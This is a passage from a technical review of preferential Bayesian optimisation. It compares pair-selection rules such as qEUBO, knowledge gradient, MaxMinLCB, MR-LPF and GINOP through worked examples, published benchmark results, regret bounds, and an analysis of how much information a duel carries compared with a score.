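The expected improvement of a pair is the average amount by which its better option exceeds the best current estimate, counting zero when neither does. It is 0.33 for A and C, and 0.31 for A and B. B has the best current estimate and can't improve on itself, so it adds nothing, whereas C has a small chance of being excellent. The rule therefore selects A and C, although it would be more useful to learn whether A is better than B.

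Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, explain that avoiding the current favourite makes sense with scores, because measuring it again can't produce an improvement, but that with duels, comparing new options with the favourite is one of the main ways to evaluate them. They construct a problem in which expected improvement never closes the gap to the best option, however many duels it gets. In their simulation with seven inputs, which began with many comparisons between one good option and random others, expected improvement stalled while their own rule kept making progress.

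### Maximising the value of the better option

Their rule, qEUBO, picks the pair with the highest expected utility of the better option:

E[max(f(x), f(x'))].

If the posterior is Gaussian, this equals

m·Φ(d/θ) + m'·Φ(−d/θ) + θ·φ(d/θ),

where m and m' are the estimated utilities of x and x', d = m − m', θ is the standard deviation of the utility difference, and φ is the standard bell curve. The first two terms favour options with high estimates. The last term favours pairs whose difference is uncertain, and it is zero for two copies of the same option.

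In the example, the value is 1.31 for the pair A and B, 1.03 for B and C, and 0.94 for A and C, so the rule compares A with B. B is the benchmark, and A is included because it might be better.

Suppose only one duel remains before the final recommendation. A rule is one-step optimal if it picks the duel that leads to the best recommendation on average. Astudillo and colleagues prove that qEUBO is one-step optimal when the person never makes a mistake.

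No duel can be worth more than the best pair under qEUBO. After any duel we could recommend the winner, so a duel is worth at least the average utility of its better option, which is what qEUBO measures. Suppose we replace a duel with one between the two options we would recommend after its two possible answers. The better of those options is worth at least as much, on average, as the outcome of the original duel, so the best pair under qEUBO is also worth at least that much.

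If we compare A with C and A wins, A's estimated utility rises to 1.03 and we recommend it. If C wins, we still recommend B. The average utility of the recommendation is 1.02. Directly comparing A with B, the two possible recommendations, would raise this average to 1.31.

When answers contain mistakes, the pair is no longer exactly optimal. For the logistic link, Astudillo and colleagues show that the pair falls short of the best error-free duel by at most 0.28 units of utility. This loss is small if utilities range over ten units, but in the example it could be nearly as large as the expected gain of 0.31.

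The same rule can choose larger sets, from which the person picks a favourite. In simulations, showing four options at a time took fewer questions to reach the same regret than showing two, and going from four to six helped less. These results don't include the extra time it takes to consider four options. A person can look at four pictures together on a screen, but has to try four room temperatures one after another, which could take all morning.

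### Allowing for wrong answers

*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, published in January 2026, drops the assumption that the next answer is correct. The knowledge gradient is the expected rise in the highest estimated utility after one more query. For duels, earlier work had approximated it because the posterior after an answer isn't Gaussian. The paper shows that the updated estimates nevertheless have an exact formula under the Gaussian link. If x beats x', the estimate for any option z becomes

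m(z) + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] · Cov(f(z), f(x) − f(x')) / √(v + 1), where τ = (m(x) − m(x'))/√(v + 1).

Here v is the variance of the utility difference, and the answer noise has variance 1. A duel has only two possible answers, so the rule finds the value of the best recommendation after each answer and averages the two values, weighted by the answers' probabilities. The formula is exact for one step ahead, given a Gaussian approximation to the current posterior.

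In the example, A has a 44% chance of beating B, and a win would raise A's estimate from 0.8 to 1.43. The expected gain is 0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19, compared with 0.31 if answers were always correct. C has a 14% chance of beating B, but a win would raise C's estimate only to 0.61. We would still recommend B, so the duel between C and B has no value under this rule.

| Duel | Standard deviation of the difference | Expected improvement | qEUBO | Knowledge gradient |
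|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| (A,C) | 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| (B,C) | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| (B,B) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

One-step lookahead can undervalue a duel. If C beat B twice in a row, C's estimate would rise to about 1.09 and we would recommend it. The knowledge gradient assigns no value to the first of those duels, because it is calculated as if every duel were the last.

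The two rules also behave differently near a peak. On the Levy function, a bumpy test surface with two inputs, qEUBO chose pairs of nearly identical points at the estimated maximum. The knowledge gradient spread its pairs around the maximum, because its model treats answers about very similar options as unreliable. After 50 queries, qEUBO had a slightly smaller shortfall, 0.0182 against 0.0191. But the simulated person in this test never made mistakes, so the knowledge gradient, which assumed noisy answers, spread its pairs more than it needed to. A real person is unlikely to answer reliably about nearly identical options, so the result may not carry over.

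### Asking about outcomes before running experiments

The two-option version of qEUBO comes from 2022 work on preference exploration by Zhiyuan Jerry Lin and colleagues. Astudillo and colleagues describe that setting as one in which a person compares the options' attributes, and determining those attributes requires a slow or costly evaluation.

The method alternates between questions and experiments. In the question stage, the algorithm uses a model of how settings affect outcomes to generate two hypothetical outcomes, and the person says which is better. For the office, these might be "21 degrees, dry air, €4 a day" and "23 degrees, humid air, €6 a day". The algorithm uses the answers to update the estimated utility of outcomes. In the experiment stage, it tries settings whose predicted outcomes look good, measures the actual outcomes, and updates the model.

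This approach is useful when describing outcomes takes much less effort than running experiments, since one set of answers can help evaluate many designs. It assumes that the person can judge an outcome from its description, and that the measured attributes cover everything they care about. The first assumption fails, for example, if an occupant has to sit in dry air to know whether it is bearable.

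### Rules that limit regret

qEUBO and the knowledge gradient aim for a good final recommendation. Several other rules come with proven upper bounds on the total regret of both options in every duel.

In each duel, POP-BO, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, uses the previous duel's challenger as the reference. It chooses the new challenger optimistically, taking the option that could plausibly beat the reference by the most. Suppose the reference is B and "plausibly" means within two standard deviations. If A could be up to 1.8 better than B, and C up to 0.5 better, A is the challenger. A then becomes the reference in the next duel, whether it won or lost. If A was a poor option, the next challenger faces a weak opponent, and the result is weaker evidence of whether that challenger can beat the best option.

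MaxMinLCB, by Pásztor and colleagues, chooses the two options together, as a game between a leader and a follower. The rule calculates a lower confidence bound on the probability that each possible leader beats each possible follower. For any given leader, the follower is the option that makes this bound lowest, so it is the strongest opponent the data still allow. The rule then chooses the leader for which this lowest bound is highest.

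Suppose the confidence band is 0.25 on either side of the estimated probability for duels involving B, and 0.35 for A against C. A's lowest lower bound on its probability of winning is 0.20, against B. B's is 0.30, against A. C's is below zero, also against A. B becomes the leader because its lowest bound is the highest of the three, and A becomes the follower because it is the opponent that gives B that bound. Choosing the leader this way limits regret, because the leader must compare well even under pessimistic estimates. The follower provides the exploration, because a pessimistic estimate of the leader's chance of winning is an optimistic estimate of its opponent's.

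In theory, MaxMinLCB considers only options that could still be the best. Under these bands, C's chance of beating B is at most 0.43, so C would be excluded. This set is hard to compute over a large continuous range, and Pásztor and colleagues left the restriction out of their experiments comparing pair-selection rules.

MR-LPF, the algorithm of Kayal and colleagues, eliminates options in rounds. In each round it repeatedly shows the most uncertain pair among the remaining options, then discards every option that another remaining option beats with high confidence. The first round may compare two bad options, but later rounds contain only options close to the best. Neither option in a pair has a special role, because both are chosen to reduce uncertainty.

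The first round has about √T duels, where T is the total budget. Each later round has about √(N·T), where N is the number of duels in the previous round, until the budget runs out. For T = 300 this gives rounds of 18, 74, 149 and 59 duels, and for T = 50 it gives 8, 20 and 22. The algorithm starts each round with an empty data set, so for T = 50 the last elimination uses only 22 answers.

### Two random draws

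Lazzaro and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which draws a utility function at random from the posterior and picks its highest point. Their algorithm, PF-TS, does this twice independently and compares the two resulting options. Both are candidates for the best option, and the differences between the draws provide exploration. González and colleagues had earlier used a random draw to choose one of the two options by its soft-Copeland score.

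Lazzaro and colleagues model utility differences, so each draw gives the difference in utility between any two options. The algorithm gives each option a value by measuring its difference from one fixed option, the anchor. The choice of anchor doesn't affect which option has the highest value, because changing the anchor adds the same amount to every value. Suppose a draw puts A 0.5 above B, and C 2.2 below B. The values of A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −2.2 if B is the anchor, and 2.7, 2.2 and 0 if C is the anchor. A is highest in both cases.

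With upper confidence bounds, however, the choice can depend on the reference option, because the uncertainty in a difference depends on both options. If each bound is the estimated difference plus two standard deviations, the bounds relative to C are 4.1 for A and 3.5 for B, so A is chosen. Relative to A, they are 2.2 for B and 1.5 for C, so B is chosen. Using these bounds therefore requires a good reason for the choice of reference.

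Because the anchor doesn't matter, PF-TS can search for each option separately. On a dial with 100 settings, it runs two searches over 100 values instead of one over 10,000 ordered pairs. It also chooses both options in the same way, so neither is always the new one.

The drawback is that both draws may pick the same option. In the example, a draw puts B highest 54% of the time, A 41% and C 5%, so 46% of duels would compare an option with itself and provide no information. An exact match is much less likely on a continuous dial, but the two options will often be close together late in the search. The version of PF-TS with a regret bound widens the spread of the draws, which makes matches rarer.

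### Choosing both options in one step

GINOP, which Ben Yahmed and colleagues published in September 2026, picks the pair that maximises

f̂(x) + f̂(x') + ω(x,x').

Here f̂ is the estimated utility, and ω is the width of the range of plausible values for the difference in utility between the two options. The first two terms favour pairs in which both options are good. The bonus ω favours pairs whose comparison would be informative, and is zero when x and x' are the same.

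If the plausible range covers one standard deviation on either side, A and B get 0.8 + 1 + 2 = 3.8, and A and C get 0.8 − 0.5 + 2.8 = 3.1, so the rule chooses A and B. With two standard deviations, the totals become 5.8 and 6.0, and it chooses A and C. The amount of exploration therefore depends heavily on the width of the plausible range. This is also true of POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, so published comparisons are hard to interpret unless every method uses the same ranges.

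### Simulated tests with a shared model

Pásztor and colleagues compared six rules for choosing the next pair. They gave every rule the same confidence bounds and tested it on eight problems, with 20 runs per problem and 2,000 duels per run.

MultiSBM comes from earlier work on dueling bandits, and Pásztor and colleagues treat it as equivalent to POP-BO when both use the same bounds. Doubler also takes its reference from recent duels. RUCB draws its reference at random from the options that could still be the best. IDS pairs the option that has the highest estimate with an informative opponent, and MaxInP selects the most uncertain pair among the plausible winners. The table gives the total dueling regret, with standard errors.

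| Problem | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | RUCB | IDS | Doubler | MaxInP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | 101 ± 14 | 163 ± 22 | 114 ± 9 | 340 ± 2 |
| Matyas | 125 ± 5 | 106 ± 7 | 106 ± 6 | 128 ± 5 | 136 ± 4 | 136 ± 6 |
| Rosenbrock | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 5 | 58 ± 7 | 58 ± 13 | 44 ± 12 | 109 ± 2 |
| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | 84 ± 0.7 | 111 ± 9 | 72 ± 2 | 120 ± 1 |
| Eggholder | 113 ± 6 | 134 ± 3 | 213 ± 40 | 141 ± 12 | 154 ± 4 | 230 ± 34 |
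| Hoelder | 141 ± 26 | 136 ± 15 | 200 ± 28 | 132 ± 15 | 154 ± 3 | 204 ± 20 |
| Michalewicz | 138 ± 14 | 155 ± 10 | 269 ± 46 | 188 ± 21 | 183 ± 11 | 260 ± 40 |
| Yelp | 175 ± 22 | 199 ± 25 | 214 ± 22 | 255 ± 22 | 263 ± 28 | 409 ± 15 |

MaxInP had the highest regret, or tied for it, on seven of the eight problems. Asking the most informative question every time leads to high regret, even when the rule has already excluded options that can't be the best.

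MaxMinLCB and MultiSBM each had the lower average on four problems, so their results are much closer than the paper's claim of consistent superiority suggests. MaxMinLCB was clearly ahead on Ackley and Eggholder, which have many local peaks, and MultiSBM was probably ahead on Matyas, which is smooth. The other gaps are small compared with their standard errors. A comfort curve for room temperature probably has one broad peak, so MultiSBM, the simpler rule, may be just as good for a thermostat.

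The Yelp problem has 275 restaurants and 20 users, and describes each restaurant by 32 numbers that a language model derived from the text of its reviews. A user's star ratings serve as the utility, and a simulator generates the duels from them. Most of the ratings are estimates. There are 5,500 combinations of user and restaurant, but Kayal and colleagues, who used the same data, count only 2,563 reviews. A statistical method filled in the missing ratings from those of other users.

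The benchmark is good evidence that these methods can handle options described by text, but weaker evidence about how they would perform in a real restaurant app. This is because nobody would answer 2,000 questions to find the best of 275 restaurants when they could rate them all with 275 ratings.

### Why the rankings disagree

Later papers ranked the methods differently:

| Source | Test | Duels per run | Runs | Result |
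|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayal and colleagues | Random smooth functions, Ackley, Yelp | Varied | 60 | MR-LPF ahead of MaxMinLCB on every problem |
| Lazzaro and colleagues | Ackley | 300 | 30 | PF-TS close to MaxMinLCB on total regret, with MR-LPF and POP-BO well behind |
| Lazzaro and colleagues | 63 catalysts | 800 | 30 | Same pattern on total regret, and PF-TS best at the end |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Ackley, 30 options | 2,000 | 20 | GINOP ahead, with MR-LPF close behind |

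MR-LPF's results change the most, probably in large part because of its rounds. By the formula for round sizes, a 300-duel search makes its third elimination after 241 duels, so poor options can remain for most of the run. A 2,000-duel search makes its third elimination after 1,120, which leaves 880 duels among the strongest options. Longer tests therefore suit MR-LPF better.

MR-LPF's ranking also depends on how regret is measured. Kayal and colleagues plotted the regret at each step, which shows MR-LPF improving sharply at the end of each round. In Lazzaro and colleagues' Ackley test, it was also competitive at the last step, but it ranked poorly because they added up the regret of all 300 duels, including the early exploration.

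The choice of test function also affects the ranking. Ackley appears in all three papers, and it was one of the problems where MaxMinLCB clearly beat the POP-BO rule in the shared test by Pásztor and colleagues. A ranking based mainly on Ackley therefore puts POP-BO at a disadvantage. The catalyst problem is a useful addition because its utilities are measured hydrogen yields for mixtures of silver, gold and zinc, but it has only 63 options, and a simulator again produced the answers.

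In each of these papers, the new method performed best or close to it. This could happen even if no one chose the tests unfairly, because researchers know their own method best and tend to test it on the kind of problem they designed it for. Kayal and colleagues also wrote their own version of the Yelp experiment instead of running the original code, so small differences in implementation may have affected the results.

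### Comparing final recommendations

The rules that aim for a good final answer also differ from one another. Astudillo and colleagues tested qEUBO on six problems with four to seven inputs. After some random duels, each method chose 150 more. With two options per question, qEUBO gave the best final recommendations on every problem except the design of a car cab. One problem used real preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. For another, the researchers fitted a model to 100 human judgements of which of two animations looked more like fire, and the model then answered the questions.

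qEUBO took between 7 and 12 seconds to choose a question. An information-based rival, which looks for the duel that reveals most about the location of the maximum, took 13 to 25 seconds. The researchers suggest hiding the delay by preparing the next question for both possible answers while the person is still deciding.

*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* compared the knowledge gradient with qEUBO and a version of expected improvement on six functions with two to seven inputs. Each method chose 100 duels, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The simulated person made mistakes in 10% or 30% of duels between options in the top 1% of the range. The knowledge gradient did best on all but one problem at the lower error rate and was competitive at the higher rate.

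Expected improvement was competitive with both other rules, although Astudillo and colleagues had found that it tends to stall. The two results are compatible because the rule stalls once the value of the current favourite is well established, which is less likely to happen in 100 duels than in 150. The newer test also used a range about 16 times as wide for each input of the Ackley function, so finding a good region took more of the duels. The rule is still a poor choice for someone who already has a reliable default setting, because that is when it fails.

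Xu and colleagues report that POP-BO performed as well as or better than existing heuristic rules on random functions, standard test functions and a thermal comfort problem. It also ran more than ten times as fast as a method based on Thompson sampling. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* points out that POP-BO uses direct evaluations of the function to set some of its parameters. Those evaluations aren't available when the only data are a person's choices, so the comparison may overstate POP-BO's performance.

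*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* compared its own method with POP-BO and the two-option version of qEUBO. On Branin, the average final shortfall was 0.031 for POP-BO and 0.042 for qEUBO. On Levy, it was 0.035 for POP-BO and 0.017 for qEUBO, and on Bukin they were almost equal, at 0.208 and 0.202. Neither rule was consistently better than the other in these results.

A better model of the answers mattered more. The paper's own method allows for differences too small for the person to notice. On the Bohachevsky function its shortfall was 0.001, compared with 0.028 when the researchers set the threshold for noticing a difference to zero. On Levy the shortfalls were 0.010 and 0.046. The simulated people had such a threshold, so the test favoured a model that includes one. Even so, the results suggest that someone building a real system should check how people answer close comparisons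 before spending much effort on choosing between POP-BO and qEUBO.

### Searching many settings at once

All of these rules search the whole range, which becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With ten possible values per setting, two settings give 100 combinations and ten settings give ten billion. With that many combinations, almost every untried one is far from any the person has compared, so the kernel provides little information about it and the model's estimate is uncertain. A rule that favours uncertain options can use all its comparisons on such combinations.

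One solution is to assume that only a few directions in this space matter. Earlier preferential methods searched along lines or within smaller subspaces, and one of them scaled to six dimensions. But if comfort depends on all ten dials, the subspace may not contain a good setting.

*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, from June 2026, instead keeps every dial and searches near a promising starting point. It adapts three methods from standard Bayesian optimisation:

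- GIPBO estimates the slope of the utility at the current setting, then moves a fixed distance uphill.
- PrefSQP estimates both the slope and the curvature from random comparisons nearby, then searches along the direction they suggest.
- TuRPBO restricts the search to a box around its current centre and changes the size of the box as the search proceeds.

In each duel, GIPBO compares the current setting with a nearby one chosen to make the estimated slope more certain. With scores, an algorithm can calculate in advance how much a measurement will reduce the uncertainty, but the reduction from a duel depends on which setting wins. GIPBO therefore calculates the reduction for each possible outcome and averages the two, weighted by their probabilities. It makes one comparison per parameter before each move, so with ten parameters and fifty duels it can move only about five times.

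The local methods did better in tests on random functions, standard benchmarks and simulated control tasks when there were many inputs and the best settings formed a steep peak. They also often had lower cumulative regret, because they used fewer duels on distant, poor options. Global methods remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer inputs, such as the thermostat.

The starting point matters more for a local search, which can stop at the nearest peak and miss a higher one elsewhere. Local search would work well for a wearable robot with a dozen adjustable parameters and reasonable factory settings, since the wearer wants to improve on those settings without trying extreme ones. A designer with no idea where to begin would do better to compare a few widely spaced options first, then start the local search from the winner.

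## How many comparisons are needed, compared with scores?

In theory, finding the best temperature doesn't take far more duels than scores, even though a duel returns one bit and a score returns a number. The best proven bounds grow at the same rate for both. But these rates leave out constant factors, which matter a great deal to someone who can ask only fifty questions.

### How much T queries can teach

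The bounds all depend on the maximum information gain, Γ(T). If the occupant scores setting B n times, with k(B,B) = 1 and noise variance 0.25 as before, the information gained about f(B) is ½ ln(1 + 4n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The first score adds 0.80 units, the second 0.29 and the tenth 0.05. A hundred scores of B give only 3.0 units in total, while one score for each of a hundred unrelated settings would give 80.

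For any set of queries, the gain is

½ log det(I + K/λ),

where K holds the kernel values between the queries and λ plays the part of the noise variance. Γ(T) is the largest value that any choice of T queries can reach. A large Γ(T) is bad news. It means that new queries still bring fresh information after many others, so the function takes a long time to learn.

For duels, the dueling kernel replaces k. The formula then treats each duel as a noisy measurement of a utility difference, although a real answer is one bit and can carry at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of information. Γ(T) therefore measures how hard the functions are to learn, and the bounds have to account separately for the limited information in each answer. Pásztor and colleagues show that the dueling kernel's eigenvalues, which determine how fast Γ(T) grows, are exactly twice those of the ordinary kernel, so the growth rate is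 the same for duels as for scores.

*On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) lists the known growth rates for three common kernels. The linear kernel allows only straight-line utilities. The squared exponential kernel, introduced earlier for temperatures, favours extremely smooth functions. The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions and has a smoothness parameter ν. At ν = 2.5, a typical random function has two derivatives. The last two columns show how much each formula grows when the number of queries rises from a thousand to a million, where d is the number of inputs to adjust.

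| Kernel | Growth of Γ(T) | Increase, d = 2 | Increase, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log T | 2 times | 2 times |
| Squared exponential | (log T)^(d+1) | 8 times | 64 times |
| Matérn, ν = 2.5 | T^(d/(5+d)) · (log T)^((10+d)/(5+d)) | 24 times | 89 times |

Theorists usually ignore powers of log T, because any positive power of T eventually overtakes them. With five inputs, this may not happen until T is very large, as the middle row shows.

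### Three bounds from one argument

Three rates for total regret have appeared since 2024, and the proofs follow a similar plan. First, the regret of a duel is at most a multiple of β·σ, where σ is the model's uncertainty about the relevant pairs and β is the multiplier that sets the width of the confidence band. Second, the squares of these uncertainties add up to at most a constant times Γ(T), because every query on an uncertain pair uses up some of the information available. Third, T numbers whose squares add up to Γ have the largest possible sum when they are all equal, and that sum is √(TΓ). Total regret is therefore at most about

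β · √(Γ(T)·T).

The regret rates differ because the multipliers differ. Xu and colleagues set the size of their confidence set with a likelihood allowance that grows like √(ΓT). Their multiplier is the square root of that allowance, (ΓT)^(1/4), which gives a regret bound of (ΓT)^(3/4). The multiplier of Pásztor and colleagues grows only like √Γ, which gives Γ√T. Lazzaro and colleagues use essentially the same band for Thompson sampling and get the same rate. For Kayal and colleagues, the multiplier is constant apart from logarithms, and the bound is √(ΓT).

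The last of these is also the best known rate for scores when f is a fixed function of bounded norm. Lazzaro and colleagues say that their method also matches the rate for scores, but they are comparing it with the standard bound for Thompson sampling with scores, which is Γ√T.

Pásztor and colleagues attribute the extra factor in the first bound to the wider confidence sets rather than to the one-bit answers. The later results support this explanation, since those algorithms get the same kind of answer and have better bounds.

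The table shows how much the bounds differ for the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. It gives the power of T in each bound, ignoring logarithms.

| Bound | Source | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ΓT)^(3/4) | Xu and colleagues | 0.875 | 0.96 | 1.125 |
| Γ√T | Pásztor and colleagues, Lazzaro and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1 |
| √(ΓT) | Kayal and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Dueling regret never exceeds T/2, even if the algorithm learns nothing. A bound that grows as T to a power of 1 or more is therefore uninformative, and with five inputs only the bound in the last row guarantees any improvement. In general, the first bound is informative only when d is less than ν, and the second only when d is less than 2ν. Pásztor and colleagues write that their bound for the Matérn kernel grows more slowly than T, but this is true only when d is less than 2ν.

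A power of 0.96 is hardly better than 1. With two inputs, halving the guaranteed average regret per duel takes about 270 million times as many duels under the first bound, 25 times as many under the second, and 7 times as many under the last.

For the squared exponential kernel, the first bound grows like T^(3/4) and the other two like √T, again ignoring logarithms. The second and third still differ by a factor of √Γ, which is about 330 by the growth formula for five inputs and a thousand duels.

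The same analysis by Kayal and colleagues gives the number of duels needed for a good final recommendation, meaning one that the best option beats with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number is proportional to d/ε² for the linear kernel, 1/ε² for the squared exponential and 1/ε^(2+d/ν) for the Matérn, where d is the number of inputs. Tightening ε from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore takes 25 times as many duels for the first two kernels. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, it takes about 90 times as many with two inputs and 625 times as many with five.

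### Choosing pairs before seeing the answers

The narrower band of Kayal and colleagues, which avoids the factor of √Γ, requires each round's pairs to be chosen without using that round's answers. The error in the estimate is then close to a weighted sum of independent random errors, with weights that depend only on the pairs, so a standard bound for such sums applies. When answers do affect later pairs, the usual proofs bound the error in every direction at once, which introduces the factor of √Γ.

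The simpler bound covers one pair at a time. To cover all pairs at once, the multiplier has to include the square root of the logarithm of the number of settings. This factor grows slowly, since going from a hundred settings to a million only triples the logarithm. A continuous dial has infinitely many settings, so the formula has to be applied to a fine grid.

The round lengths are chosen so that no round adds much more regret than another. With T = 10,000, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112 duels. After a round of N duels, the uncertainty about the surviving pairs is roughly √(Γ/N), which limits the regret per duel in the next round. The second round's regret is therefore at most about 1,000 × √(Γ/100) = 100√Γ, which equals √(ΓT). The third and fourth rounds have the same limit; for the third, the Calculation is 3,163 × √(Γ/1,000). The first round has only √T duels, and its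 regret is at most half that number. Even a million duels need no more than six rounds, so the total regret stays within a small multiple of √(ΓT).

### What lopsided duels do to the bounds

The rates above leave out the curvature constant κ, which depends on the most one-sided duel. κ is 9.5 for the three temperatures and about 22,000 when utilities range from −5 to 5.

The full bound from Pásztor and colleagues is proportional to κ²Γ√T. Going from the first of these values of κ to the second multiplies κ² by more than five million. In the analysis by Lazzaro and colleagues, the bound grows roughly in proportion to κ, because the multiplier β and the sum of the uncertainties each contribute a factor of √κ. The proof also multiplies the result by 85.

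MR-LPF, the algorithm of Kayal and colleagues, avoids most of the dependence on κ by eliminating options. If the first round is long enough, every surviving option beats every other survivor with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Over that range 1/μ' is at most 16/3, so the proof can use 6 in place of κ from the second round on.

"Long enough" here means that the total number of duels, T, exceeds a threshold T₀, and the first round still has to use κ itself. Kayal and colleagues correctly describe T₀ as a constant, since it doesn't depend on T, but it is very large. For the three temperatures, with the kernel values used earlier and B = 2, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives a threshold of about 5.6 billion duels. The first round alone would take 75,000 duels. The threshold grows roughly as the fourth power of κ, and if the utilities were 5, 0 and −5 instead of 2, 1 and 0, it would be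 about 2 × 10²³ duels.

So the theorem removes κ from the rate but puts it into the waiting time. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary, since the algorithm worked well in simulations with 300 and 2,000 duels. However, those simulations didn't use the theorem's multipliers. In the test on Yelp restaurant ratings, utilities ran from −3 to 3, so κ could reach about 400. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives a multiplier of about 75 in the first round and more than 9 in later ones. The researchers tried five values between 0.01 and 2 and chose 0.1. The experiments therefore show that eliminating options in rounds can work, but they don't test the theorem's guarantee.

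Ben Yahmed and colleagues deal with κ without using rounds. For kernels, the bound for their algorithm GINOP is, up to logarithms and constants,

2Γ√T + κΓ³.

The first term contains the slope of the link at a tie, which is 1/4, because a good search ends up comparing near-optimal options with each other, and these are nearly tied. Duels have this advantage over yes-or-no questions about one option. If an occupant answers "Is this comfortable?" and the best setting almost always gets a yes, the answers stay on the flat part of the curve even when the search succeeds.

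Lopsided duels do occur early on, and the second term accounts for them. That term grows with T only through Γ, so for very smooth functions the first term eventually dominates. How soon depends on κ. If Γ were 5, the two terms would be equal at about 14,000 duels for κ = 9.5 and about 76 billion for κ = 22,000.

For rougher functions, the second term may never become the smaller. Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume that ν is greater than 3d/2. With ν = 2.5, this assumption holds for one input, as in their test on the Ackley function, but not for two. With two inputs, the second term grows like T^0.86 and the first like T^0.79.

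They conclude that learning from preferences is "as statistically efficient as learning from direct reward observations". This is best supported when utility is linear in d features, where the leading term of the regret bound is d√T, matching a known lower bound. In the kernel case the leading term is Γ√T, which is a factor of √Γ above the best rate for scores.

### Why one bit can be enough

A one-bit comparison can be about as informative as a numerical score because the score is noisy. When two options have similar values, most of what the difference between their noisy scores can reveal is in its sign, which is the kind of information a comparison gives.

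Fisher information measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from an observation. With many independent observations, the variance of a good estimate is about 1 divided by the total information. Suppose the true utility gap is h, and the person feels h plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, picking x if the result is positive. If they could report that noisy difference as a number, each report would carry information 1/s².

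The choice reveals only the sign. The probability of picking x is p = Φ(h/s), and the information in a yes-or-no answer is the squared slope of p divided by p(1 − p). The slope is φ(h/s)/s, where φ is the bell curve, so the share of the information that survives is

φ(u)² / [Φ(u)(1 − Φ(u))], where u = h/s.

At a tie, φ(0)² = 1/(2π) and the denominator is 1/4, which gives 2/π, or 64%.

| Gap, in noise standard deviations | Chance of picking the better option | Information kept by the choice |
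|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The results are similar for the logistic link. A choice keeps 75% of the information at a tie, 59% for A against B and 31% for A against C. It keeps about 0.01% at a gap of 10, where κ reaches 22,000.

A duel between close options gives about a third less information than a numerical difference, so it takes about 1.6 duels to match one difference. As a search closes in on the best option, more of its duels are between close options. The extra duels add only a constant factor, which does not change the growth rate.

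Lopsided duels lose information about the size of the gap between two options, but an optimiser can drop C without an estimate of how much worse it is than A. It only needs evidence that C is worse, and a few duels can provide that. If A's utility is higher by 5, A will almost certainly win five duels in a row, whereas if the utilities were equal, it would do so only once in 32 tries.

The figure of 64 per cent overstates the information in a duel relative to a single score, because it compares the duel with a numerical difference, which takes two scores. Suppose the occupant already knows setting B well and wants to place a new setting near it. If each feeling of comfort has noise variance σ², one score of the new setting carries information 1/σ². A duel against B has noise from both settings, with total variance 2σ², and keeps only 2/π of the information in the numerical difference, which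 leaves 1/(πσ²). It therefore takes π duels, a little over three, to match one score.

### Could any method need fewer?

An upper bound shows that some algorithm does at least as well as the bound. Establishing that comparisons need as many queries as scores requires a proof that no algorithm can do better.

For scores, Scarlett and colleagues proved such a limit in 2017. Their proof uses a utility function that is flat except for one small bump of height ε, which could be in any of many places. The norm bound B limits how narrow the bump can be, and for a Matérn kernel the number of possible places grows like (B/ε)^(d/ν). With B = 2, ε = 0.05 and ν = 2.5, this is about 19 places with two inputs and 1,600 with five, ignoring constants. Distinguishing the bump from a flat function takes on the order of 1/ε² noisy scores. Multiplying this by the number of places gives 1/ε^(2+d/ν), the same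 rate that Kayal and colleagues achieve with duels.

The hiding argument also makes it plausible that duels have the same limit. The bump can be hidden in the same places, and detecting it in any one of them means comparing points of nearly equal utility, which takes only a constant factor more duels than scores.

Kayal and colleagues give a more direct argument. Anyone with two noisy scores can turn them into a duel by recording only which is higher. Any method that succeeds with T duels can therefore be run on 2T scores, so the number of duels needed is at least half the number of scores needed. This argument requires the noise to match, but the logistic link corresponds to scores with Gumbel noise, while the limit for scores assumes Gaussian noise. They therefore present it as an informal justification of their bound. The argument would be sound with the Gaussian link, but their upper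 bound is for the logistic link.

If the errors in a person's scores are the same as those behind their choices, T comparisons can therefore never be more useful than 2T scores. Comparisons can be the better option only if people choose more accurately than they score, or if one choice is easier to collect than two scores.

All these results treat f as fixed and allow for the worst function within the norm bound. Takeno and Iwazaki instead assume that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. For scores, they prove that with high probability the total regret of Thompson sampling grows like √T up to logarithms, for the squared exponential kernel and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. The factor of √Γ disappears because a random draw is rarely flat with a hidden bump. It usually has one highest peak, clearly above the others and shaped like a parabola near the top. Takeno and Iwazaki also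 show that the expected regret from choices that fall short of the maximum by more than a fixed tolerance grows only like a power of log T.

The comparison bounds in this section don't use that assumption, so they don't show that comparisons do as well as scores in the random setting. Even for scores, the exact limit in that setting is unsettled, and Takeno and Iwazaki describe a rigorous proof of optimality as an open problem.

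### How much cheaper does a duel have to be?

Kayal and colleagues write in their abstract that "the same number of preferential samples" is enough. Their theorem supports only the same order of samples, which would hold even if comparisons needed four or forty times as many queries as scores.

Lazzaro and colleagues tested both scores and pairwise comparisons on their catalyst problem, with hydrogen yields rescaled to a possible range of 0 to 10. One version of Thompson sampling received noisy scores, and another received choices simulated from the Bradley-Terry model. Over 800 queries, averaged across 30 runs, the version with scores had markedly less regret than any of the methods that used comparisons. The same happened over 300 queries on the Ackley function.

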